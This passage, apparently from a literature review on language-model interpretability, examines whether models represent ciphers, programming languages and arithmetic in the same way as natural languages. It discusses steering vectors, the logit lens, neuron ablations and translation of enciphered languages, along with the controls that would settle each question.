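- 10 definitions of new words, such as "ballet" and "radio", without a request for a cipher
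- 50 ordinary questions
- 50 similar questions that asked for the answer in a cipher.

GPT-4o then identified the languages in each reply. If a reply contained several, each one counted. If a reply was presented as being in a language but was not recognisable as that language, GPT-4o labelled it "alleged".

Llama 3.1 8B often stopped answering in English, but it didn't simply switch to ROT-13. These are some of the languages that appeared:

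| Strength | Languages in the replies |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | Swahili, Welsh, Somali and Greek several times each; Inuktitut, Gujarati and Esperanto once each |
| 1.0 | Lithuanian, Yiddish, Welsh and Croatian several times each; Khmer three times |

None of these is among the eight languages Llama officially supports. When the prompt asked for a cipher, the only ciphers that appeared were ROT-13, Pig Latin and base64.

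The experiment did not work in Qwen or Gemma. Strengths below 20 had little effect, and higher ones mostly produced random output. The researchers think they may have chosen the wrong layers or prompts for these models.

They found a weaker version of the effect in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. It produced Welsh, Old English and German, but it described many of its replies as being in other languages, including Polish, Greek, Latin and Norwegian, when they were not.

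Gross and colleagues then repeated the experiment with shifts of 7 and 21, which they had picked at random. These are the results for ordinary questions:

| Vector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| ROT-7 | Pali or Sanskrit, Norwegian, Slovak, Latvian, Samoan, Yoruba | English, ROT-13, Caesar, Azerbaijani, Tibetan, Sanskrit characters |
| ROT-21 | Mostly English, with some ROT-13, Korean, Polish or Slovak, Greek, Russian, Chinese and Lithuanian | English, ROT-13, Caesar, Korean, Slovak or Czech, Polish, Lithuanian |

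On the definitions and cipher prompts, the smaller model answered mostly in ROT-13 with either vector. The larger model produced ROT-13, Pig Latin, Atbash and a lot of reversed text. Gross and colleagues suggest that the models default to shifts of 3 and 13 because they have learned those shifts better. This explanation fits the earlier evidence that models handle common ciphers more accurately.

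### Ciphers on the map of languages

For both Llama models, the researchers also averaged the embeddings (vectors taken from the model) of 45 prompts for each of 16 natural languages and ten ciphers, and plotted the averages. The ciphers formed a cluster. German, French, Spanish and Japanese were in separate clusters, while three other languages were closer to the ciphers, particularly to ROT-13:

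- Inupiaq, an Inuit language of Alaska
- Kalaallisut, the Inuit language of Greenland
- Amharic, which also had unusual geometry in Meyer and Buys's study.

The plots show only two dimensions, but Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states have 4,096. Two points close together in a plot can be far apart in the other dimensions. The paper gives no distances in the full space, so it is unclear how close these languages are to the ciphers.

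### The case for overlap

The strongest argument for overlap is that adding a vector computed only from English and ROT-13 examples led the model to write many replies in other natural languages, often ones with little training text. If the model represented ROT-13 completely separately from natural languages, the vector should have produced ROT-13, failed attempts at it or nonsense.

The plots support the same conclusion without using a steering vector. The effect also appeared in two Llama models and with two other shifts, so it doesn't depend on anything specific to ROT-13. One plausible explanation is that a model that has seen little Somali or ROT-13 represents both partly through a general direction for unfamiliar text, and only partly through directions specific to each.

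### Could leaving English look like sharing?

A vector for "ROT-13 minus English" adds ROT-13 and removes English. A vector for "Welsh minus English" also removes English, so the two vectors are similar even if ROT-13 and Welsh have nothing in common. Suppose the three are perpendicular unit vectors:

English = (1, 0, 0), ROT-13 = (0, 1, 0), Welsh = (0, 0, 1)

The differences are:

ROT-13 − English = (−1, 1, 0)

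Welsh − English = (−1, 0, 1)

Their cosine similarity is:

((−1) · (−1) + 1 · 0 + 0 · 1) / (√2 · √2) = 1/2

The ROT-13 and Welsh vectors have a cosine of 0, but their differences from the English vector have a cosine of 0.5. Adding the ROT-13 difference vector therefore also moves the hidden state half as far in the direction of the Welsh difference vector. If the English vector were twice as long as the other two, the cosine between the difference vectors would rise to 0.8.

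In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, Xie (2025) computed steering vectors in Gemma 2 9B for instructions to answer in one of ten languages, subtracting hidden states for prompts without the instruction from those for prompts with it. Most pairs of language vectors had a cosine above 0.45, which Xie interprets as shared structure between languages. But vectors for unrelated languages could have about the same cosine, because they all come from adding an instruction to the same kind of prompt. The vectors for "write in capitals" and "write in lower case" also had a cosine above 0.5, although the instructions are opposites.

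Xie also found one sparse autoencoder feature that the instruction activated in all ten languages, but considers it irrelevant to producing any particular language. Most of the selected features had cosines close to zero. These features aren't differences from a common baseline, so they don't have the problem that such a baseline causes.

Such vectors can still be useful after English is subtracted. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) computed "language minus English" vectors for 19 languages from parallel texts. Closely related languages had similar vectors, even though English was the baseline for all of them. Adding the vectors to Llama 3.1 8B raised its average accuracy on a multilingual mathematics test from 61.0% to 65.9%. They chose the layer and strength separately for each language.

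The common baseline raises the similarity between all the vectors, so the overlap claim needs evidence that the ROT-13 vector is closer to the vectors for Welsh and Somali than to those for French and German. Gross and colleagues don't report these comparisons.

A shift away from English also can't fully explain which languages appeared. In the example, the ROT-13 vector has a cosine of 0.5 with both "French minus English" and "Welsh minus English". Because French is much more common in the training text, a shift away from English alone should make the model switch to French more often than to Welsh.

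*Language Arithmetics* (2025) switched off neurons associated with English in Llama 3.1 8B, and in a few cases the model fell back on Spanish, French and Russian. The ROT-13 vector instead produced Welsh and Somali, which suggests that it did more than remove English. However, the two experiments changed the model in different ways, so the comparison is only indirect.

### Unfamiliar text and short tokens

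ROT-13 and low-resource languages may share features that have little to do with language. Llama probably splits most enciphered words into short tokens, and it may do the same to many Somali or Inupiaq words. If the hidden states encode that a text consists of unusual fragments, a ROT-13 vector will push the model towards any language that is split this way. The vector would have the same effect if the hidden states encoded unfamiliarity in general, such as high uncertainty about the next token.

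We can add this to the example. Let English, French, Welsh, ROT-13 and random strings each have their own perpendicular unit vector. Then give Welsh, ROT-13 and random strings one more unit vector in common, which represents short tokens. The table shows the cosine of each difference vector with "ROT-13 minus English":

| Difference vector | Nothing in common | Short tokens in common |
|---|---|---|
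| French − English | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Welsh − English | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Random strings − English | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Welsh − French | 0.00 | 0.33 |

When short tokens are included, the ROT-13 vector is closer to Welsh than to French, as Gross and colleagues' results suggest. But it is as close to random strings as it is to Welsh. In this example, the model represents ROT-13 and Welsh similarly only because both consist of fragments, not because it processes them as languages.

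The same explanation could apply to the plots. Inupiaq and Kalaallisut have very long words, which tokenisers often split into many pieces, and Amharic has its own script. The plots don't subtract English, so a shift away from English is a less likely explanation than fragmentation or unfamiliarity.

Whether a shared direction for unfamiliar text would count as overlap depends partly on the definition of overlap. Such a direction would be a real property of the model and could explain the change in output, but it would not show that the model has linked ROT-13 with Welsh in particular, or that it uses the same computation for both.

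### Problems with the steering experiment

Even without a specific alternative explanation, the steering results are hard to interpret for several reasons.

**Llama can't write ROT-13 reliably.** It scored 0 out of 30, so it's unclear what the vector represents. Llama may recognise ROT-13 as a type of text without being able to produce it. If the vector pushes the model towards output it can't produce, the model may fall back on another language. A Leetspeak vector would be a useful comparison, since Llama got 12 of 30 Leetspeak answers right. Gross and colleagues made one but don't describe its results.

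**The effect appeared only in Llama models.** Qwen was the best of the three open models at writing ciphers, but steering it had no clear effect. This is only weak evidence against overlap, because the method may need different settings for each model. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that Gross and colleagues used. Lee and Padhi's team searched by hand for a suitable strength and set of layers for their own steering vectors.

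**The vector may contain more than the difference between ROT-13 and English.** Lee and colleagues' method combines the hidden states from both sets of examples, subtracts their mean and finds the direction in which they vary most, called the first principal component. Suppose four texts have these hidden states:

| | Cooking | Football |
|---|---|---|
| English | (0, 0) | (10, 0) |
| ROT-13 | (0, 4) | (10, 4) |

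The mean difference between ROT-13 and English is (0, 4), which is correct. But the hidden states vary most along the first dimension, so the first principal component points from cooking to football. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) shows that the mean difference recovers the right vector when every pair differs by the same amount, while methods based on principal components often don't. The problem may be small here, because a model represents English and ROT-13 very differently. Comparing the vector with the mean difference would show whether it is.

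**Disrupting a model can change its language.** Gross and colleagues added a vector at each of eight layers, and these changes accumulate. Interventions that don't involve a cipher have also made models switch languages. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* reports that disabling certain neurons in Llama 3 8B usually produced gibberish but sometimes gave coherent answers in another language. In Llama 3.2 1B, Verma and colleagues replaced the activations of neurons specific to Hindi's native script with those neurons' activations for English. The model often switched from Hindi to English, and sometimes to other languages such as Bengali.

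The choice of layers could also matter. *CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and Bäumel, 2026) found that language-specific structure emerges mainly in later layers. A push at layers 7 to 14 may move the model away from English before its representations become specific to another language.

**GPT-4o identified the languages.** The paper reports no check by native speakers or by a standard language-identification program. GPT-4o could easily label distorted text as Welsh if it contained a few Welsh-looking words. ROT-7 text also looks much like ROT-13 text, so some of the ROT-13 labels could be wrong unless GPT-4o decoded the replies correctly. The "alleged" category helps, but it also relies on GPT-4o.

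The labels also aren't limited to low-resource languages, since Greek, Korean, Polish, Russian and Chinese all have abundant text online. "Outside Llama's official list" may therefore describe the labeled languages as a group better than "low-resource" does.

### Which experiments could settle the question?

The paper reports no control with random strings, the simplest test of whether the results depend on ROT-13. Researchers could build a vector from random letters with the same word lengths and letter frequencies as the ROT-13 text. If this vector also made Llama answer in Welsh and Somali, the results could be explained without a special link between ciphers and these languages. Adding a random vector of the same norm at the same layers would show how much of the effect comes from disrupting the model.

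Using a different baseline could test whether the similarity comes from moving away from English. In the simplest version of the example, "ROT-13 minus English" and "Welsh minus French" have a cosine of 0 because they subtract different languages. Enciphering French text and subtracting ordinary French would also show whether the similarity depends on English.

Another option is to subtract the average of all the other languages. If n languages and ciphers have perpendicular unit vectors, any two of the resulting vectors have a cosine of −1/(n − 1), or about −0.11 when n is 10, so a clearly positive cosine would suggest real similarity. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) used this kind of baseline for natural languages. Its vectors grouped by language family but also shared a component across families, so subtracting English can't be the only reason language vectors resemble each other.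 Nobody appears to have added ciphers to such a comparison.

Researchers could test the effect of fragmentation by splitting the English, French and Welsh texts into pieces as short as those in the ROT-13 text before computing the vectors. In the example, every text would then have the short-token vector, so subtraction would cancel it and the cosines with the French and Welsh vectors would both return to 0.50. Matching the total length of the texts also matters, because Lee and colleagues warn that averaging hidden states over all tokens may introduce a length-related bias.

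These controls would show what the vectors have in common, but not whether the model uses the same computation for ciphers and languages. Testing that requires activation patching. For example, researchers could prompt the model to translate the ROT-13 word for "book" into French, then copy the hidden state at the end of that word into a prompt that asks for the French translation of the Welsh word for "lemon".

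If the patch changes the answer to the French word for "book", later layers can use the concept from the ROT-13 word in a prompt about Welsh. A general concept space would give the same result, so to show a special link with low-resource languages, the patch would have to work better with Welsh or Somali than with German or Spanish, after controlling for how well the model understands each language. Researchers could also swap only the part of the hidden state that identifies the cipher or language, to test whether the model uses the same mechanism to identify both.

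Patching requires a model that can decode ROT-13, which rules out the Llama model in the original experiment. Researchers could use a more capable open model, or train Llama further until it can read and write ROT-13. Training Llama would also let them test whether the ROT-13 vector still produces Welsh and Somali once the cipher is familiar. If the effect disappeared while the model's command of those languages stayed the same, unfamiliarity would be the more likely explanation.

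## Do programming languages and arithmetic use the same representations as natural languages?

Unlike enciphered English, Python and arithmetic notation don't follow English grammar, so they can resemble English only in meaning or vocabulary. "5 + 3" and "five plus three" mean the same thing but share no symbols. Python programs, though, contain English keywords and usually English names. If English words appear in a model's middle layers while it processes code, the reason could be either shared meaning or shared vocabulary.

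### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that a model maps different types of input into a common space, works on them there in the middle layers, and converts the result back in the last ones. They took the name from a theory in neuroscience, in which one region of the brain combines information from separate regions for sight, hearing and other senses. The hypothesis makes two predictions:

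1. An input a is closer to an input b of another type with the same meaning than to an unrelated input u of that type: cos(a, b) > cos(a, u).
2. In the middle layers, the logit lens gives a higher probability to the next word in the model's dominant language than to the next token in the input's own form.

The second prediction extends the "flower" experiments to new types of input, and testing it relies on the same imperfect method. Wu and colleagues therefore also used English words to change hidden states and checked whether the output changed as expected.

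In a comparison of 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations, the representations of a sentence and its translation were more similar than those of unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. This was true of Llama 2, Llama 3, BLOOM and Baichuan 2, a model trained mostly on Chinese. When Llama 3 processed Chinese Wikipedia, the English version of the next token was more probable than the Chinese one from about layer 17 to layer 31. When Baichuan 2 processed English text, Chinese was more prominent in the intermediate layers. BLOOM had no clearly dominant language in those layers, so a model can represent translations similarly without English or Chinese being dominant.

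A steering vector computed from the English words "Good" and "Bad" also changed the sentiment of Llama 3's Spanish and Chinese text. It worked about as well as vectors from words in those languages.

### Arithmetic expressions

Wu and colleagues compared expressions in numerals with expressions in English words. For "5 + 3", there were three kinds of comparison:

| English expression | Relation to "5 + 3" | Pairs of this kind in the study |
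|---|---|---|
| five plus three | Exact translation | 1,123 |
| two plus six | Same value | 13,293 |
| forty plus nine | Different value | 1,247,836 |

Exact translations had high similarity, but this is weak evidence because the vectors for "5" and "five" are already close before the first layer. Expressions with the same value, which could contain different numbers, were also more similar than expressions with different values. This suggests that the hidden states encode the result of the sum, but sums with the same value also tend to contain numbers of similar size, which could explain part of the difference.

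The logit lens gave a less clear result for arithmetic than for Chinese. After an unfinished expression such as "8 = 5 +", the numeral "3" and the word "three" had about the same probability until around layer 25, when the numeral became more likely.

The intervention gives stronger evidence. The researchers took expressions such as "4 = 1 + 3" and tried to make the model write 2 instead of 3:

1. Save hidden states from English prompts that imply a number, such as "Eight equals to five plus", which implies three.
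2. Subtract the state for "three" from the state for "two".
3. Add the difference at the plus sign in a late layer.

With a strong enough vector, the model wrote "4 = 1 + 2 + 1", or the equivalent for another sum, in up to 90% or slightly more of the 846 cases. Later layers can therefore turn a direction taken from English words into a numeral. Wu and colleagues see the extra "+ 1" as a sign that the vector changed the model's reasoning. But the model could also have added it because it had just written "2" and the sum was incomplete.

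### Python, images and sounds

For code, Wu and colleagues couldn't test the first prediction, because a Python program rarely has an exact English equivalent. Instead, they applied the logit lens to Llama 2 at selected points in Python programs. At 6,923 commas, mostly in lists such as "[1.0, 2.0, 3.0]", the middle layers gave "and" a higher probability than the actual next token. At 540 places where a function call needed a value, they gave the name of the value's role, such as "start" or "end", a higher probability than the value.

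They then tried to change how Llama 2 writes calls to Python's "range" function. "range(10)" counts from zero to nine, and "range(0, 10)" does the same with the start written out. Adding the output vector for "start" and subtracting the one for "end" at the opening bracket made Llama 2 write the longer form in up to 67% of 159 cases.

The study also covered formal semantics, a notation for who does what in a sentence, along with images and sounds. For images and sounds, it used models that accept these inputs as well as text. The evidence differs between the types:

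| Type of input | Closer to its English equivalent than to unrelated English? | Logit lens | Result of the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other languages | Yes | English first in English-heavy models | Sentiment changed |
| Arithmetic | Yes | Words and numerals about equal | Numeral changed in up to about 90% of cases |
| Python | Not tested | English first at selected points | Function call changed in up to 67% of cases |
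| Formal semantics | Yes, except in BLOOM | Correct role only after adjustment for the model's preference for "agent" | Not tested |
| Images | Yes | Correct colour word first in just over 20% of cases at most | Colour changed in over 80% of cases at the best layer |
| Sounds | Yes | Words matched the sound | Answers about animals changed |

Formal semantics is therefore the only type with evidence of similarity but no causal evidence, while Python has causal evidence but no similarity test. In the image experiment, the researchers showed the model two colours, replaced the hidden states for one with a vector from the English name of a third, and counted a success only if the model also named the untouched colour correctly. The vector therefore couldn't succeed just by making the model more likely to say the new word everywhere.

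Vectors derived from English can therefore affect how a model processes other inputs. As in other steering experiments, though, the model may not use these directions on its own.

### Seven programming languages

Wu and colleagues' code experiments used only Python and Llama 2. In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared seven programming languages: C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP and Python. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and CodeLlama 7B, a version of Llama 2 trained further, mostly on code. They used 581 programs from a teaching website, each available in all seven languages.

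The models translated programs from each language to every other after four short examples. At each layer, the researchers took the ten most probable tokens from the logit lens and checked them against an English dictionary and the keyword lists of 22 programming languages.

In the first half of the layers, neither English words nor programming-language keywords had a noticeable probability. Both rose sharply from around layer 15, at first exceeding the probability of the correct next token, then fell as the correct token overtook them. English words had the highest total probability, followed by the keywords of all programming languages combined. Among individual programming languages, keywords from the output language had the highest probability, followed by those from languages such as C++ and C#. The input language had less influence.

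In one example, CodeLlama translated a loop from Java to Rust, which writes a range of numbers with two dots. Before the model produced the dots, its intermediate layers showed words such as "range", "until" and "interval". All of these are English words and some are used in other programming languages, but none is a keyword in Java or Rust.

The size of the word lists may affect these results. A dictionary contains far more words than any list of keywords, so a random token is more likely to count as English than as code. C++ and C# also have some of the longest keyword lists. Many correct tokens were variable names, numbers or punctuation, which the keyword lists don't include.

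Kargaran and colleagues also measured alignment among the programming languages with MEXA, which checks whether each program is closest to its own translation. The scores averaged about 0.9 near the end of the network. C# aligned best overall, only slightly ahead of Java and the other C-like languages. JavaScript aligned best with Python and PHP. However, programs for the same problem used the same variable names, so the model could have matched some of them by those names rather than by their logic.

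The researchers also used LAPE, the entropy measure for neurons, to look for neurons specific to English or to one of 11 programming languages. In Llama 3.1, setting a language's neurons to zero usually harmed predictions in that language more than in other languages. The difference was much smaller for C# and Java, which were also the best-aligned languages. In CodeLlama, only removing the English neurons clearly harmed one language more than the rest. Neurons exclusive to one programming language were mostly in the last three layers, where the model chooses the exact tokens.

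Kargaran and colleagues summarise how natural and programming languages compare in English-heavy models:

| Property | Natural languages | Programming languages |
|---|---|---|
| English appears before the output | Yes | Yes, but many English words are also keywords |
| Strong alignment | With English | With other programming languages, such as C# |
| Neurons specific to English | Hard to remove without harming other languages | Removable with little harm to code |
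| Neurons specific to one other language | Easy to find | Inconsistent, and hard to find for C# and Java |

The second row doesn't show that programs are closer to each other than to English, because the researchers had no equivalent English texts for comparison. The third row may partly reflect the choice of languages, since English was the only natural language included and its "specific" neurons may respond to prose in general. Still, if the models needed these neurons to process code through English, removing them should have damaged code more.

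### Neurons and concept layers in code models

Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, found that LAPE works poorly for code. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the neurons it identified as specific to Java slightly improved the model's Java, and removing the Python ones harmed JavaScript more than Python. They therefore designed a score that combines a neuron's activation with its effect on predictions:

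score(neuron, language) = average of |activation| · |gradient|

The gradient measures how much a small change in activation would change the prediction error. A neuron with an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.04, while one with an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.6 scores 0.3. Yin and colleagues counted a neuron as specific to a language if its score in that language was at least 1.5 times its score in any other, and kept the highest-scoring ones.

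They then set these neurons to zero and had the model write programs, with three attempts per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved:

| Neurons set to zero | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 49.4 | 46.3 | 34.8 | 40.9 |
| C++ | 6.7 | 31.7 | 48.2 | 25.0 | 31.1 |
| Java | 43.3 | 27.4 | 45.1 | 35.3 | 45.7 |
| Python | 29.3 | 36.6 | 7.9 | 26.8 | 9.2 |
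| Go | 38.4 | 49.4 | 44.5 | 4.3 | 43.9 |

Removing each set of neurons damaged its own language most, but sometimes damaged others too. Removing the Python neurons also destroyed most of the model's JavaScript ability. Doing the same in Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, a larger model built for code, hardly affected JavaScript, so the overlap between the two languages varies between models. Small differences in the table mean little, since removing the same number of random neurons sometimes lowered a score by more than a third.

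Another set of neurons, less than 1% of the total, scored highly in all five languages. Removing these neurons reduced every score to zero in both models. The experiment tested only programming, so they may be necessary for producing any text, not only code.

Yin and colleagues also looked for "concept layers", which encode what a program does mostly independently of how it is written. They measured the cosine similarity between the representations of programs that solve the same problem in different languages, and trained a linear probe to predict each token's grammatical role. In Llama, similarity was high in layers 8 to 15, and the probe was least accurate at layer 9. Qwen showed the same combination in layers 31 to 43. A baseline of unrelated programs would make the result stronger, since a layer can represent all programs similarly.

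Llama's concept layers end at about the layer where Kargaran and colleagues found that English words start to become probable in the same model. The similarity between programs in the concept layers therefore doesn't depend on the model already predicting an English word confidently.

### English meaning or English vocabulary?

Several of the English words in these experiments also appear in code. "And" is a Python keyword, and "start" and "end" are common names in programs and their documentation. Wu and colleagues' comparison is some evidence that the "and" at the commas comes from English, because "or" and "not" are also Python keywords but had lower probabilities there. English speakers also put "and" before the last item in a list, where Python doesn't allow it. For "start" and "end", the vectors could come from code as much as from ordinary English.

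Renaming the variables in a program removes much of its English without changing what it does. Yin and colleagues replaced each name with a random string of two to seven characters, left keywords and library names unchanged, and kept only programs that still passed their tests. The hidden states in the concept layers stayed similar to those for the original programs. English variable names are therefore unlikely to be the only source of the similarity in those layers, though the remaining English words could contribute.

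Readable names affect what models can do with a program. *When Names Disappear* cites earlier work in which simple renaming caused substantial drops in performance, and *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) found that renaming sometimes changed a model's conclusions about a program even though its behaviour stayed the same. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) reviews earlier work in which random and misleading names both made models worse at searching for code and recognising equivalent programs, and misleading names often did more harm. If models treated names only as arbitrary labels, misleading names would do no more harm than random ones, so models seem to use the English meanings of names when they process code. This doesn't mean they process loops or conditions as English sentences.

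Code with non-English keywords could separate meaning from vocabulary more directly. In Cohere Labs' *Language, Decoded*, researchers trained Tiny Aya further on Python files after replacing the keywords with Chinese, Spanish or Urdu ones. Here are some of the results with prompts in Chinese or Urdu:

| Training | Test | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English Python | Chinese sentence judgement | 29.1% to 31.3% |
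| Python with Chinese keywords | Chinese sentence judgement | 29.1% to 35.3% |
| Python with Urdu keywords | Urdu topic classification | +12.0 points |
| Python with Urdu keywords | Urdu reading comprehension | +5.9 points |

The Chinese results are hard to interpret. Guessing would score about 33% on this test, so the training may only have taught the model to give answers in the right form. The scoring method also had a large effect. After training on files translated entirely into Urdu, the model scored 15.5% on topic classification when only the exact expected answers counted, but 51.8% when the researchers also accepted answers in Urdu.

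These tests measured only the model's answers. Researchers could test whether its internal representations depend on English keywords by applying the logit lens while it processes Python with Chinese keywords, or while Baichuan 2 processes ordinary Python. If Baichuan 2's middle layers showed the Chinese word for "and" at the commas in a list, English vocabulary in the code couldn't explain it.

### Separate components for language and calculation

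Some experiments have found specialised components, so a common space may not mean that the same components process everything. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) adapted a test that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave 18 models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, then selected the units (single dimensions of the hidden state after a layer) that responded much more strongly to the sentences.

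They then removed the top 1% of these units from ten of the models. Given "The quick brown fox", the intact models continued with "jumps over the lazy dog", but without the language units they produced gibberish. Removing the same number of random units usually left the sentence unchanged. Removing even 0.125% of the units clearly lowered scores on three sets of language tests.

The units also responded less to equations and C++ code than to natural language, but this doesn't show that the model can process equations or code without them. AlKhamissi and colleagues didn't test whether removing the language units harms arithmetic or programming, and Martin Schrimpf, who heads the laboratory, confirmed in EPFL's *A step towards understanding machine intelligence the human way* (2025) that they had not checked the models' other abilities. They did use a different test to look for reasoning units,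 but in only three of the ten models did removing the units it selected harm performance on mathematics problems more than removing random units did.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested the missing combination in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Their 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning, and reasoning about physical and social situations. Formal reasoning included arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of short Python programs. For each task, they used pairs of questions with a small difference, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", and estimated each neuron's importance as:

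importance = (activation on the first − activation on the second) · gradient

The gradient here measures the neuron's effect on the choice between the two answers. Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, then replaced their activations with those from the alternative question to see which tasks suffered:

| Neurons from | Drop in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Drop on tasks of other kinds |
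|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Arithmetic and Python shared more neurons with each other than with language tasks. This may partly be because some of the Python programs contained arithmetic.

The method can also miss neurons that a model needs for both language and arithmetic. A neuron that helps the model read numbers might have an activation of 3 for both "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". The difference is zero, so the method estimates the neuron's importance as zero, even if the model couldn't answer either question without it. The results therefore show that models use mostly different neurons to tell answers apart in grammar and in arithmetic, but not that they can calculate without the language neurons.

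Specialised neurons are compatible with a semantic hub, because neurons with different functions can read from and write to the same hidden state. In the models Han and colleagues studied, the four kinds of task mostly relied on different neurons, though these were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers. But arithmetic problems written in numerals and in English words shared many neurons, so which neurons a model uses for these problems seems to depend more on the operation than on the notation.

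## Can a model learn an unseen or invented language from examples?

Suppose a prompt asks for an English translation of "Okjí ok áfí plíko yo osoñztó". This is the Spanish sentence "Esta es una frase de ejemplo" (this is an example sentence) with every letter replaced by another. A model could decode the text into Spanish and translate that. It could also treat the text as an unknown language and rely on information in the prompt, such as that "plíko" means "sentence".

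If the language is real, the model may instead use what it learned about that language in training, which would look like learning from the prompt.

Most experiments on this question use in-context learning, in which the model's weights don't change and all its information about the language comes from the prompt. Learning this way is much harder than it was for the models trained from scratch on millions of enciphered tokens.

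### A grammar book for Kalamang

Tanzer and colleagues (2023) began this line of research with Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea that models had apparently not seen in training. They tested models on 100 pairs of Kalamang and English sentences, using prompts with various combinations of word-list entries, passages from a grammar book and translated sentences. With this help, the models could translate to some extent.

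A grammar book contains both explanations and translated examples, and either could have helped. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the two and found that almost all the improvement came from the examples. Results were similar for Nepali and Guarani, two low-resource languages that models have seen in training. Fine-tuning a conventional translation model worked about as well as giving a language model the grammar book.

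It is hard to be sure that a model knows nothing about a real language. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) point out in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* that even a very rare language may resemble a better-known relative or neighbour. Enciphering a well-known language avoids much of this problem and gives researchers dictionaries and test sentences they would not have for Kalamang.

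### Ten enciphered languages

In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) enciphered German, Turkish, French, Spanish, Telugu, Hindi, Marathi, Vietnamese, Czech and Polish. They shuffled vowels only with vowels and consonants only with consonants, so that the result still looked like a language. They gave each enciphered language an invented name and told the model, for example, that "Serra" was a newly discovered Romance language.

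They then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to translate 100 short texts per language, adding help in stages:

1. The enciphered text alone, with a list of the names in it
2. Dictionary entries for its words
3. Three translated examples, chosen for their similarity to the text
4. Dictionary entries for the basic forms of inflected words
5. Grammatical labels for each word, such as "plural" or "past tense"
6. A short description of the language's word order and grammar.

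Given only the text, GPT-5.1 scored under 5 BLEU in every language. It wrote fluent English that had nothing to do with the input. For example, it translated a Marathi sentence about not needing a software library as "The wise river carries stories to the distant mountains."

Translation into English improved as the researchers added material, and the dictionary mattered most. When they replaced it with one that covered nearly every word form, the score for German rose by more than 10 points on xCOMET, a trained measure of translation quality. But the translations remained poor. Even with all six kinds of help, only 11.9% of them did better than the worst possible score in an automatic check, which gives that score to any text with a critical error.

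The extra material hardly helped when models translated from English into the enciphered languages. Measured by meaning, the output was little better than replacing each English word with its dictionary entry, and 99% of the texts received the worst score. One deciphered output translated "in other words" into French as "dedans autre mots", roughly "inside other words". Models also tend to have more trouble producing real low-resource languages than understanding them. Bafna and colleagues suggest that a reader can often guess what a sentence means from its words, while a writer also needs to know the grammar and the usual phrases.

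Translating through a related language improved the grammar. The researchers first translated the English into Marathi, then asked GPT-5.1 to translate the Marathi into enciphered Hindi, and did the same with other related pairs. The word order was more natural in all three languages they checked by hand.

The model also answered multiple-choice questions in the enciphered languages. It did better when it translated a question into English before answering, even though it had the same information either way. Models decoding rare shift ciphers similarly do better when they write out the steps. In both cases, the model may be unable to do the whole process internally.

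### Could GPT-5.1 break the cipher?

If GPT-5.1 had recovered the original Spanish or Hindi, its scores would not be evidence that it had learned a new language. Bafna and colleagues therefore asked it directly to break the cipher. They gave it 150 texts in five of the languages and told it to guess the original language, work out the method, decipher the text and translate the result.

The model usually guessed that the original was English, although it often identified Polish correctly. Whatever it guessed, the deciphered text scored under 5 BLEU against the original. Trying to decipher also made the translations slightly worse. The scores below are for chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters a translation has in common with a reference, on a scale from 0 to 100:

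| What the model received | Translate | Decipher, then translate |
|---|---|---|
| Enciphered text alone | 26 | 23 |
| Enciphered text and all the help | 42 | 36 |
| Original text | 61 | – |

Given only the enciphered text, the model produced output unrelated to the input, so fluent but irrelevant English scores about 26. With all the help provided, the score rose a little under halfway from 26 to the score for normal translation.

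Marmonier and colleagues designed a more complicated cipher because earlier studies had found that models could decipher simple ones. GPT-5.1's failure does not necessarily contradict those studies, because their example of a simple cipher is the Caesar cipher, which has only 25 possible shifts, some of them common online. Shuffling 5 vowels and 21 consonants separately gives 5! × 21! (about 6 × 10²¹) possible keys, so the model is very unlikely to have seen the right one before. A short text also contains too little evidence to work out the key easily. A model built for the purpose can solve ciphers of this kind, so the failure of GPT-5.1 with these prompts does not show that neural networks in general would fail.

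GPT-5.1 may not have learned each language from nothing, even though it failed to decipher the text. The prompt included the language's family, so the model could have used Romance grammar learned in training without recovering a single Spanish word.

### Can models learn from explanations?

Marmonier and colleagues revisited whether grammatical explanations help. Their cipher replaced some letters with single letters and others with pairs, such as "b" with "ko". They applied it to French and Latin phrases, using a new key for each of 1,400 test items. In half of the French items, they also reversed the order of the characters.

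Every prompt included the dictionary entries the model needed. Some prompts added the relevant passages from a grammar book, and others added only the translated examples from those passages. For example, the plural of the French word "corail" (coral) is "coraux". The dictionary gives only the singular, so to translate "the corals" the model has to find the plural rule in an explanation or infer it from examples.

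The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when it reasoned step by step:

| Item | Into the new language: examples | Into the new language: grammar passages | Into English: examples | Into English: grammar passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
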